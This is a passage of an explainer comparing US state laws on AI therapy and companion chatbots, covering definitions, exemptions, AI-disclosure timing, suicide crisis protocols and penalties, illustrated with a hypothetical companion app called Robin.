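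| Robin leads a ten-week course of behavioural therapy for depression. | High risk | High risk if the provider designed the course | Mental health chatbot |
| Robin promotes a mattress after a user mentions insomnia. | Not covered by the Act | Not covered by the Act | Prohibited if the app is a mental health chatbot |

Illinois is the hardest state for the app as it stands. The provider could reduce the risk by describing the service as self-help and preventing Robin from assessing users or making treatment plans, but it would still be unclear whether the Act covers intimate, unscripted conversation. In Nevada, the provider has more control over its legal exposure through how it describes and designs the app. In Utah, it could comply with the chatbot law at modest cost for a service funded by subscriptions.

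### Later laws

By September 2026 at least eight states had laws aimed solely at mental health bots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. They report that Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed the first three. Delaware fits this group poorly because the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* concerns medical professions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the roles it closes to AI are nurse, physician and physician assistant. A provider there therefore has more reason to worry about naming a chatbot "Doctor Robin" than "Counselor Robin".

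In 2025, California restricted titles more broadly with AB 489, which bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that developers and deployers are under the jurisdiction of the licensing board for the relevant profession.

| State | Main restriction | In force | Enforcement or legal basis |
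|---|---|---|---|
| California | Wording that implies a health care licence | 1 January 2026 | Health care licensing boards |
| Delaware | AI as a licensed nurse, physician or physician assistant, and use of those titles | 23 April 2026 | Professional licensing code |
| Vermont | Offering or advertising mental health services without a professional | 17 June 2026 | Professional licensing |
| Rhode Island | Offering or advertising therapy without a licensed professional | 22 June 2026 or 1 January 2027 | Professional licensing |
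| Tennessee | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 | Consumer protection law, including private suits |
| Maine | Offering or advertising therapy without a licensed professional | 29 July 2026 | Unfair trade practices law and licensing boards |
| Colorado | Wording that implies therapy, a therapist's endorsement or a therapist's confidentiality | 12 August 2026 | Consumer protection law, and licensing law for therapists |

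Sources disagree about when Rhode Island's therapy law takes effect. Becker's Behavioral Health gives the later date, while Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) gives the earlier one for the state's rules on therapists and 1 January 2027 for a separate chatbot law. Providers would be wise to assume the therapy law already applies. In Tennessee, the right to sue comes through the state's consumer protection act, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026), which is less authoritative than the statute.

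Some later laws are less restrictive of tested products than the Illinois Act, which has no exception for FDA-authorised chatbots. Maine exempts AI used solely in approved research or authorised by federal health agencies, according to the law firm Orrick. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that is a medical device, and it permits studies supervised by an ethics board.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) limits how licensed and registered practitioners deliver therapy. For everyone else, it restricts the wording of an AI system's advertising, interface and replies. This is narrower than the ban on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's Behavioral Health describes. The law exempts coaching, journaling, mood tracking and other wellness tools if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.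 A disclaimer therefore has legal value in Colorado, and the example app should carry one.

Missouri also bans advertising AI as able to provide therapy or a mental health diagnosis, effective 28 August 2026 (Ungovr, *Missouri*, 2026). The ban is part of a large health care bill that the governor signed on 13 July (Quinn and Spoerre, *Missouri governor signs wide-ranging bipartisan healthcare bill into law*, 2026). Several companion chatbot laws, including Nebraska's, contain similar clauses, and Connecticut restricts companion chatbots that could offer mental health services to minors.

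California's SB 903 would have gone further. It would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through AI except under the bill's rules, and from advertising a companion chatbot as psychotherapy, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*.

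These laws can remove a product from a state before any official brings a case, as happened with Ash in Illinois. States can also use older licensing laws, as Pennsylvania did when it sued the maker of Character.AI over a bot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

### False authority and accountability

Supporters of these laws argue that professional titles lead people to trust advice that no professional has checked. Gretchen Rydin, a sponsor of Colorado's law, told Digital Health Insights (2026) that patients mistake chatbots for legitimate therapy. Companies have a commercial reason to encourage this mistake. Earkick, for example, adopted the word "therapist" so that people searching for a therapist would find its app.

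The other main concern is accountability. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers (NASW-NV) objects to platforms that offer "therapy" without credentials or oversight. Illinois law requires therapists to keep what clients tell them confidential, and a therapist who mistreats a client can lose their licence. A chatbot has no licence, and although its provider can be fined, the advice may have been given without anyone judging whether it was sound.

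Professional self-interest is also one of the motives for these limits. Illinois's stated aims included protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Associations of therapists, psychologists and behavioural health providers sponsored California's SB 903, together with a health workers' union. Their interest is a reason to look harder at a complete ban on delivering AI therapy, which protects licensed workers from competition however good the software becomes, but it does not refute the concern about false authority.

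### Access to care

Opponents reply that many people cannot find a therapist. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903. Padilla's office cited the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots, but people in those areas would also lose out if a useful product disappeared. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be acting too early and denying its residents a safe and effective new treatment.

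Whether AI therapy is "safe and effective" is disputed. A shortage of therapists shows that people need help, and the Therabot trial shows that one chatbot can provide some under staff supervision, but neither shows that an unsupervised commercial app would help someone in rural Nevada.

A ban on delivering AI therapy can also obstruct the research that would settle the question. The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning regulation*, a bill to amend the Illinois Act, proposed exempting clinical research at academic medical centres, partly because such research could extend treatment to underserved people. The bill would have required real-time monitoring and allowed AI only alongside licensed professionals. Limiting professionals' use of AI could reduce access to care too. In testimony reported by the Sun Journal, a witness named Whitcomb-Smith warned that keeping Maine's psychologists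 from using AI could worsen staff shortages.

The bans may also not cover much of the use that worries their supporters, because most of the young people who told the JED Foundation and Surgo Health that they used AI for mental health had used tools not designed for it. If a state blocks an app like Ash, a distressed user can still open a general-purpose assistant and have much the same conversation. A ban on false titles burdens users much less, because it removes the misleading claim and leaves the product available.

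Therapy is hard to distinguish from support under either kind of ban. Illinois counts reassurance and empathy in response to distress as "therapeutic communication" when they occur in a clinical or professional setting, but friends offer both too. Colorado's legislators tried to reduce the difficulty by listing permitted wellness tools. Even there, a provider has to decide whether its chatbot is coaching a tired user or treating a depressed one, and the user may not know whether she is tired or depressed.

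## Which products the state companion chatbot laws cover

By December 2026, twelve US states had enacted companion chatbot laws. These laws can apply to a provider that never mentions mental health, because coverage depends more on how the software converses than on how it is advertised. Covered providers generally must make AI disclosures, maintain a crisis protocol and, in most states, take extra care with minors.

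The duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company supplies the underlying language model (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). The provider of the example app therefore cannot leave compliance to its model supplier. The provider's location matters little. California's law, for instance, covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state.

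### Definitions based on a relationship

New York's first companion law covers AI "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user, which may be a friendship as well as a romance. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the official text of the section, the system must simulate the relationship by doing all of the following:

1. It retains information about earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and encourage further use.
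2. It asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct reply.
3. It sustains a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A chatbot that lacks any one of these features is outside the definition. A provider could therefore take its chatbot outside the law's scope by reliably stopping it from bringing up the user's feelings unprompted.

California's SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition is slightly broader than New York's because it does not mention stored user history or unprompted questions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

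California's law also uses "capable of" where New York's uses "designed to." A provider can argue in New York that it never designed its product as a companion, but that argument is weak in California if users can befriend the product.

Neither definition is precise. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight* notes that California leaves "social needs" and "anthropomorphic features" undefined, and that New York's "prior interactions or user sessions" has several possible meanings. For example, lawyers could disagree about whether a chatbot retains a prior interaction if it stores a user's messages only until she closes the window.

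Like New York and California, half of the other ten states (Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) cover a chatbot only if it has human-like features and a continuing relationship with the user. Tobey and colleagues identify broader wording in only the remaining five.

### Definitions based on conversation

The five broader laws, in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, cover a bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. A provider therefore cannot avoid them by removing the bot's memory or making it less warm.

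Eichen and Leong sort the laws differently, into three approaches to scope. They put only Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest group, where the law covers any conversational AI service that is open to the general public and primarily simulates human conversation. The word "primarily" may exclude a product such as a map that answers an occasional spoken question. Connecticut's place is less certain, so a provider there should read the statute rather than rely on either classification.

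New York's second law, S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), restricts chatbot features for minors and has the widest definition. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". AI companions, as defined in the earlier law, are one example. The definition would also cover a homework helper or a chatbot that discusses only recipes, unless an exemption applied.

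### Exemptions

A broad definition can cover few products if its exemptions are also broad. Tobey and colleagues report that all the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes or for other narrow functions.

New York's first law exempts a system that a business uses solely for customer service or strictly to tell people about its products. California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, but the statute does not specify whose use counts. If a customer confided in a shop's returns bot every evening and the bot responded warmly, the shop could no longer be sure that California's exemption applied.

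Both states also exempt business and research tools. New York's exemption covers a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a product can have other uses and still qualify. California again requires that the bot be used only for the listed purposes. S9051B is stricter still, exempting a customer service or productivity bot only if it cannot respond on other topics, although systems for a company's internal use do not have to meet this condition.

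California exempts video game characters whose replies are limited to the game. To qualify, a character must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game. New York's first law has no exemption for games.

California's exemption for voice assistants covers stand-alone devices, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response in the user. A phone assistant is not a stand-alone speaker, so the law would cover it unless another exemption applied or it fell outside the law's definition of a companion chatbot.

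Some of the 2026 laws may also exempt chatbots built into another service. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found this exemption in bills in Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026, but not in Georgia's. Legislators amended several of these bills before passing them. Hawaii's enacted law lacks the usual business and game exemptions, and a provider there would need to check whether it kept this one.

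### Twelve states and fourteen statutes

Published counts of these laws differ slightly. Eichen and Leong counted eleven states in June 2026, when Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature. That month, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave a total of twelve but named only eleven. It described them all as enacted in 2026, although California and New York had passed their first laws in 2025. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve in September, including Hawaii.

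The table below lists fourteen statutes in twelve states that specifically regulate companion or conversational chatbots. It excludes statutes aimed solely at AI therapy. New York and California each appear twice because both adopted a second law, on minors, in autumn 2026.

| State | Bill | Definition based on | In force | Enforcer | Private right of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A3008C | Relationship | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | No |
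| California | SB 243 | Relationship | 1 January 2026 | Injured users, in court | Yes |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | Relationship | By September 2026 | Attorney general | Limited or none |
| New York (minors) | S9051B | Any ongoing exchange with generative AI | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | No |
| California (minors) | SB 1119 | Relationship, where it amends SB 243 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Injured users, where it amends SB 243 | Yes, where it amends SB 243 |
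| Rhode Island | – | Relationship | 1 January 2027 | – | – |
| Colorado | HB 26-1263 | Conversation | 2027 | Attorney general | Limited or none |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Conversation, though sources differ | 2027 | – | – |
| Georgia | SB 540 | Relationship | 2027 | Attorney general | Limited or none |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | Conversation | 2027 | Attorney general | Limited or none |
| Iowa | – | Conversation | 2027 | – | – |
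| Nebraska | LB 1185, as introduced | Conversation | 2027 | Attorney general | Limited or none |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | Relationship | 2027 | – | Yes |
| Washington | HB 2225 | Relationship | 2027 | – | – |

"Limited or none" is based on Transformer's March 2026 comparison of the bills, and later amendments may have changed this. A dash marks a detail to look up in the enacted text.

California's SB 1119 amends SB 243 and adds a new chapter to the state's business code, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The amended part keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and its right to sue. Connecticut has no separate chatbot act. Its companion rules are part of a much wider AI law, which AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026) describes as comprehensive.

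More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states during the year, including one in Michigan that has passed one chamber. Arizona's legislature passed HB 2311, but the governor vetoed it in June.

### Classifying four products

Whether a law applies depends on whether the provider has users in the state, whether the product fits the law's definition, whether an exemption excludes it and whether the law is in force. The results below are inferences from the wording of the statutes, and no court has ruled on these products.

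**The example app.** Robin remembers past conversations and talks about the user's life. Its follow-up questions about a difficult meeting probably count as unprompted and emotional, so it would meet all of New York's conditions. It also meets California's because its provider advertises relief from loneliness, a social need. The conversation-based laws easily cover it. No exemption applies, because Robin is neither a business tool nor part of a larger service.

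The app is therefore already subject to the laws of New York and California, and very probably Hawaii's. The other states' laws will apply to it in 2027. Selling only to adults does not change this, because none of the definitions above depends on the user's age. If the provider stopped Robin from asking about feelings, New York's first law might no longer cover the app, but it would still be a companion chatbot under California's law.

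California's definition probably covers **ChatGPT**. It gives human-like answers and can return to earlier conversations, and some people use it for comfort or company, so OpenAI would struggle to show that it is used only for productivity. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, the lawyers VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned that SB 243 could cover general assistants in this way. OpenAI later supported SB 1119. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) names OpenAI among the companies that could be liable under SB 1119.

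New York's first law is harder to apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI can argue that it designs and markets the product primarily for research and efficiency, and did not intend it to simulate a relationship. OpenAI's publicity may weaken this argument. Knobbe Martens notes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted a coming version of ChatGPT that could "act like a friend".

State laws with conversation-based definitions probably cover the stand-alone ChatGPT app, unless OpenAI can show that conversation is not its primary function. Washington's law uses a relationship-based definition, and The Daily Herald reported while the bill was pending that it would cover ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. A relationship-based definition can therefore cover much more than products marketed as companions.

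California's companion chatbot law exempts a video game character that runs on a language model if the studio has limited it to discussing the game. Suppose an innkeeper in a fantasy game remembers which quests a player has finished, and the player mentions that her parents are divorcing. The exemption holds if the innkeeper replies that it can only talk about the game, but if it consoles her and asks about the divorce the next evening, the studio has lost the exemption and may be running a companion chatbot.

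The wording requires that the character *cannot* discuss the forbidden subjects, so an instruction that it usually follows may not be enough. The studio would need to test whether players can persuade it to leave its role. New York has no exemption for games, but the first law probably doesn't cover the innkeeper as long as it discusses the player's quests and not her life. In Hawaii, too, the studio would have to argue that the innkeeper sustains no human-like relationship.

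A meditation app might mainly offer a library of recordings but also have a chat window. If the chatbot only recommends recordings and answers billing questions, it is close to customer service and exempt in most states. If it remembers a user's quarrel with her sister and asks the next day whether they have made up, it is a companion chatbot in New York and California, whatever the rest of the app does.

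A middle version answers any question about stress but forgets everything when the session ends. It probably falls outside the relationship-based laws because it cannot sustain a relationship. It may still simulate human conversation, so in Colorado or Idaho the provider would try to use any exemption for chatbots inside another service. A small wellness company might benefit from wording that critics associate with much larger companies.

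### Lobbying over the definitions

How broadly a law defines a companion chatbot determines a company's costs, and technology companies have worked hard to influence the definition. In 2025 they opposed California's AB 1064, a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, partly because of its definition of an AI companion. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that receives money from Google, argued that almost every AI tool would meet that definition. He feared that the bill would discourage companies from developing educational tools for children.

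By 2026 the dispute had moved to the exemptions. Transformer found that bills in six states closely resembled Oregon's but added similar concessions to industry. Five of them included the exemption for chatbots housed within another service, which Transformer warned could exempt companies such as Google and Meta from the rules. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

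NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (September 2026) reports that the technology industry has been heavily involved in drafting many state bills. According to NPR, some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots from their rules. Many of the bills follow California's SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry.

Google did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its role in the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress told Transformer he had seen no model bill, but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. Similar wording in several states suggests coordination, though legislators also copy one another's bills, and companies may lawfully propose amendments.

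Kovacevich's complaint about breadth is partly justified, because under a definition like the one in S9051B, a company that offers a narrow teaching tool has to prove that it qualifies for an exemption. But exempting chatbots based on the type of product they are in is a poor solution, because a teenager can have the same intimate conversation in a stand-alone app or inside a social network. California's game exemption matches the risk more closely because it depends on whether the character can have that conversation.

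## Telling users they are talking to AI and responding to a suicide risk

All twelve states with companion chatbot laws require an AI disclosure and a crisis protocol, according to Tobey and colleagues. Both requirements protect adults as well as minors. The states differ on how often a provider must repeat the disclosure, and on what the chatbot must do when a user who already has a hotline number keeps talking about suicide.

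### When the notice is due

New York requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the duty applies even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person.

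The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires that adults be told they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and it sets no interval for repeating that notice. Oregon and Hawaii apply similar tests. Hawaii's legislators considered requiring a notice every three hours for users generally but replaced it with an hourly one for minors, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95* (2026).

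The table shows the intervals in all twelve states. The entries for Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island rely on MultiState.

| State | Adults | Users the provider knows are minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start and every three hours | Same |
| California | If a reasonable person would be misled; no interval | Always, with a reminder every three hours |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would be misled; no interval | Always, with a reminder every three hours |
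| Hawaii | If a reasonable person would be misled; no interval | Constantly visible, or at the start and hourly |
| Connecticut | If a reasonable person would be misled: constantly visible, or at the first interaction in 24 hours and every three hours | Same, but hourly |
| Washington | At the start and every three hours | At the start and hourly |
| Colorado | Every three hours | Every three hours |
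| Iowa, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Idaho, Nebraska | No interval | Every three hours |
| Georgia | Every three hours | Hourly or every three hours; sources differ |

MultiState reports that Georgia requires a notice every three hours for all users, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* gives the interval as one hour for minors. A provider can satisfy both readings by notifying minors every hour. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that providers may adopt the hourly notice for all users, because one setting is easier to run than two.

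### Notices in a seven-hour session

If a New York user opens the example app at 8 p.m. and talks to Robin without a break until 3 a.m., the provider must give her three notices, at 8 p.m., 11 p.m. and 2 a.m. An hourly rule would require seven, one every hour from 8 p.m. through 2 a.m.

The app can sometimes show fewer notices in New York. If she had already seen an opening notice at lunchtime, the app could skip the one at 8 p.m. and show only the later two.

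Breaks make the calculation less certain because New York's statute does not define a continuing interaction. If the user put her phone down for forty minutes, the provider might argue that a new interaction, and a new three-hour period, began when she returned. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft from the state's attorney general, would close this gap. Under the draft, a continuous interaction includes temporary pauses and can extend across several conversations or chatbot profiles, so switching from Robin to another persona would not start a new one.

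The Colorado draft also requires a notice at the start of the first interaction on each calendar day. It is unclear whether a conversation that runs past midnight needs another notice. The safest approach in any state is to measure the interval from the last notice the user saw, and to show another after midnight where the law requires one each calendar day.

### How visible the notice must be

"Clear and conspicuous" leaves much to the provider's judgement because most of the statutes do not specify the size or position of the disclosure. A line in the terms of service would almost certainly not meet the standard.

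Colorado's draft is far more specific about constantly visible notices, which the user must be able to see throughout the conversation without scrolling, clicking or hovering. The notice must stand apart from the chat, be in the same language as the conversation and use a font at least as large as any other text on the interface. For products without a screen, the draft requires that minors hear a spoken notice louder than the conversation.

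The font rule could be awkward on a phone, where a notice as large as the app's main heading would leave less room for the conversation. An adult-only service could avoid the rule by using timed notices. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General invited comments until 26 October 2026 and promised a revised draft, so the final wording may differ. The rules are due to take effect with the statute on 1 January 2027.

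### Chatbots that claim to be human

A chatbot can contradict the notices its provider is required to display. From January 2027, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from producing any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the disclosure.

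The second part also covers statements that only imply Robin is human. If Robin explained a slow reply by saying it had been putting the children to bed, the remark would conflict with the notice. Fiction is harder to judge, since a user might ask Robin to play a ship's captain who insists he is flesh and blood, and Washington has no general exception for role-play. A cautious provider would let the story continue but have Robin break character whenever the user sincerely asks whether it is human.

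The duty is to take reasonable measures, so one false reply does not necessarily break the law. But a provider would find it much harder to defend itself if it had never tested how Robin answers "Are you real?"

Tobey and colleagues describe Washington as going furthest here, and report that several other states apply such a rule only to minors. But the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects all users in nearly the same words. Hawaii's narrower rule requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from passing as human when the user is seeking or receiving crisis help.

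### Whether reminders help

The case for telling users at the start that they are talking to AI is strong. Someone who believes a person is typing may reveal secrets or feel obligations because of that belief, and one sentence can correct the mistake. Washington's legislators were particularly worried that chatbots could make it harder for minors to distinguish human from artificial interaction.

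The case for repeating the disclosure is weaker. A user who already knows that Robin is software learns nothing from a third reminder in one evening, and her attachment may not depend on mistaking it for a person. The legislative findings in Washington and Hawaii cite no study in which reminders reduced dependence or harm.

A reminder could also hurt. If one comes due just after a user has written that she has nobody else to talk to, she may read it as a rejection. The statutes set a maximum gap between notices but do not forbid an earlier one, so providers can reduce this risk by showing the notice early, at a natural pause such as a change of subject.

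Colorado's draft would give some providers a reason to test how their notices affect users. When judging how often a spoken notice must be repeated, officials would consider whether the provider had tested users' understanding and whether the disclosure "supports safer decision-making".

### The crisis protocol in four states

State laws such as New York's make it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a crisis protocol. The table compares New York and California with Oregon, whose law takes effect in January 2027, and Hawaii, whose law took effect when the governor signed it on 14 July 2026. The last two columns draw on the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026).

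| Step | New York | California | Oregon | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reasonable efforts | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | "Evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm |
| Response | Reasonable efforts to address the risk | Prevent suicide and self-harm content | Prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm | A protocol for responding, and no passing as human |
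| Referral | 988, a crisis text line or another suitable service | A crisis service such as a hotline or text line | 988, with contact details and a link | Reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service |
| Escalation | Not specified | Not specified | Further intervention based on "clinical best practices and expertise" | Not specified |
| Publication | Not specified | Protocol online and a yearly report to the state | Protocol and yearly report online | Yearly report to the state |

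#### Detection

None of the three statutes that refer to evidence-based methods defines them, but Colorado's draft does so for its own law. Under the draft, a method must be scientifically validated, including tests of its sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag). Examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the self-harm question in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

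These tools are hard to transfer to a chatbot. They rely on a person's answers to set questions, but a chatbot usually has to infer risk from whatever the user writes. Evidence that the questionnaire works does not show that software can recognise the same risk in a joke, a song lyric or a remark about being tired of everything. The FDA's advisory committee had similar doubts about detection by AI.

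A provider could have Robin ask every user the questions, but routine screening for depression would be evidence of a medical purpose. A safer approach would be to have clinicians label test conversations using a validated scale, and then measure how well the output of the app's software matches their labels.

Some states require detection of other dangers as well. Washington includes eating disorders, and Connecticut includes a clear risk of imminent physical violence.

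#### Response and referral

The chatbot must avoid making the situation worse. California requires a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, while Oregon's wording focuses on content that encourages suicide or self-harm. New York's law has no separate rule about content, but a chatbot that encouraged self-harm would probably not meet the law's requirement of a reasonable effort to address it.

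Referral is the easiest step to check because an official can see whether a hotline number appears. Oregon requires a working link as well as contact details, and allows the chatbot to refer users under 25 to a youth peer-support line instead. Washington accepts either an automated reply or one that involves a human. A referral may matter most to users who haven't confided in anyone else.

#### Escalation

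Many users will ignore the first referral. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, Oregon's law requires the provider to use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. The provider will probably need clinicians to write that part of the protocol. Connecticut has a similar standard for the second referral. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

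The Oregon law does not specify the further intervention. It might mean asking the user directly about their immediate safety, encouraging them to call a particular friend, or transferring them to a trained staff member. None of the four laws in the table expressly requires a provider to have staff monitor conversations or to call emergency services, though the Therabot trial did rely on staff to monitor messages.

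Colorado's draft suggests that providers explain to the attorney general when a case goes to human review, what threshold triggers that review and when the company contacts emergency services. It also suggests that they describe any situation where the software detects a risk but offers no crisis resource and involves no human.

#### Publication

From 1 July 2027, California providers must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the provider's protocols for responding to suicide risk, without identifying users. The office then publishes the data. The first report will cover 2026, so providers should already be counting referrals.

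Hawaii's reports begin in January 2028. Washington requires providers to publish the protocol and the number of referrals on their website and in the app. Colorado's draft sets a deadline of 1 July 2027 for the first report, which must cover all of calendar year 2027. This is presumably a drafting error, since the year will be only half over.

### How a protocol can fail

A count of referrals is hard to interpret because even accurate software produces many false alarms when the risk is rare. Many chatbot conversations involve talk of suicide, as the weekly figure for ChatGPT shows, but they are a small share of the total.

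Suppose the example app hosts 100,000 conversations in a month and 200 of them involve a real suicide risk. The invented figures below compare two settings of the same detection software. The sensitive setting wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, and the strict setting 0.1%.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk that it detects | 180 | 140 |
| Conversations at risk that it misses | 20 | 60 |
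| False alarms | 998 | 100 |
| Total referrals | 1,178 | 240 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 15% | 58% |

In a California report, the strict setting would make the app appear to have far fewer users in danger, although the users are the same. Colorado's draft would improve on this by requiring reports to include the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that were correct. But the share of correct referrals can also mislead, because the strict setting looks almost four times as accurate even though it misses 40 more people.

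The number of missed cases is therefore essential. Colorado's draft requires providers to explain how they identify and measure failures to detect a risk, but a provider can estimate how many failures occurred only by having people review a sample of conversations that the software did not flag.

False alarms also do harm. A user who is given a hotline number after complaining that her commute is killing her may learn to ignore the message, even when she later needs it. This harm is probably smaller than that of missing a crisis, which favours the sensitive setting as long as the referral is brief and does not end the conversation.

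Safeguards are also weaker in long conversations. Software that checks each message separately can miss a risk that emerges only from vague remarks made over several hours. A language model also bases each reply on the preceding conversation, so a long exchange in a hopeless tone can influence what it writes next. Testing with one alarming message reveals neither problem. Colorado's draft suggests that providers explain how they evaluate risks that develop through repeated interactions, and it treats signs that recur across a user's interactions as grounds for escalation. To detect recurring signs, the app has to store very sensitive information, such as a record that a user was in crisis last week.

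A protocol can also work as written and achieve little if the software detects a suicidal remark and displays a hotline number but then lets the persona carry on as before. In New York, the provider could argue that it had supplied the detection and referral named in the statute. The attorney general could answer that the law requires reasonable efforts to address the risk and that its list of steps is not complete. Oregon's wording leaves less room for argument if the user raises the subject again. In lawsuits such as the one brought by Adam Raine's parents, courts may consider what more a provider was required to do.

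### Penalties

New York's attorney general can seek a court order to stop a violation of either duty, and penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund.

California and Oregon let users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The user must show an injury, which would be difficult if the only violation was a missing notice and she already knew that Robin was software. A failure to respond properly to a suicide risk could lead to a much larger claim for actual losses.

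Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its consumer protection law. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) explains that users can sue there too, though the law sets no fixed damages, according to LexBlog. Hawaii also treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices but doesn't allow private lawsuits under its Act. In Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

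### The example app

New York, California and Hawaii already require the example app to have a crisis protocol. New York also requires timed notices that the user is talking to AI. The provider could argue that California and Hawaii don't require a notice because no reasonable adult would mistake Robin for a human, but this is a poor reason to omit one sentence when Robin has a human name and remembers past conversations. California also requires the app to tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, even though the provider sells only to adults.

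A permanent label reading "Robin is AI, not a person" would be a sensible first step. Connecticut accepts a constantly visible notice. New York and Washington require notices at set times and do not state that a permanent label is enough, so the app should also show a message at the start and every three hours, or every hour if the provider knows that the user is a minor.

The crisis protocol needs more work. If a user writes at 1 a.m. that she no longer wants to be alive, Robin should drop the evening's topic, say plainly that it is software and cannot send help, and give her a direct link to 988. If she writes something similar ten minutes later, the app should follow a procedure written by clinicians instead of just repeating the link. It also should not open the next evening's conversation with a cheerful question about Monday's meeting.

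The provider should test that sequence both at the start of conversations and late in long ones, and repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the language model. Hawaii's Act does not make a model's developer liable for a companion that another company built with the model, so if an update weakened Robin's response, the provider could not shift responsibility under that law to its supplier.

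## Extra duties when the user is a minor

As of September 2026, ten of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws had imposed extra duties on providers for users under 18. Tobey and colleagues name New York and Rhode Island as the exceptions, but New York enacted its own rules for minors the following month. All these duties depend on the provider knowing which users are minors, and the states differ on how hard it must try to find out.

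### When a provider counts as knowing a user's age

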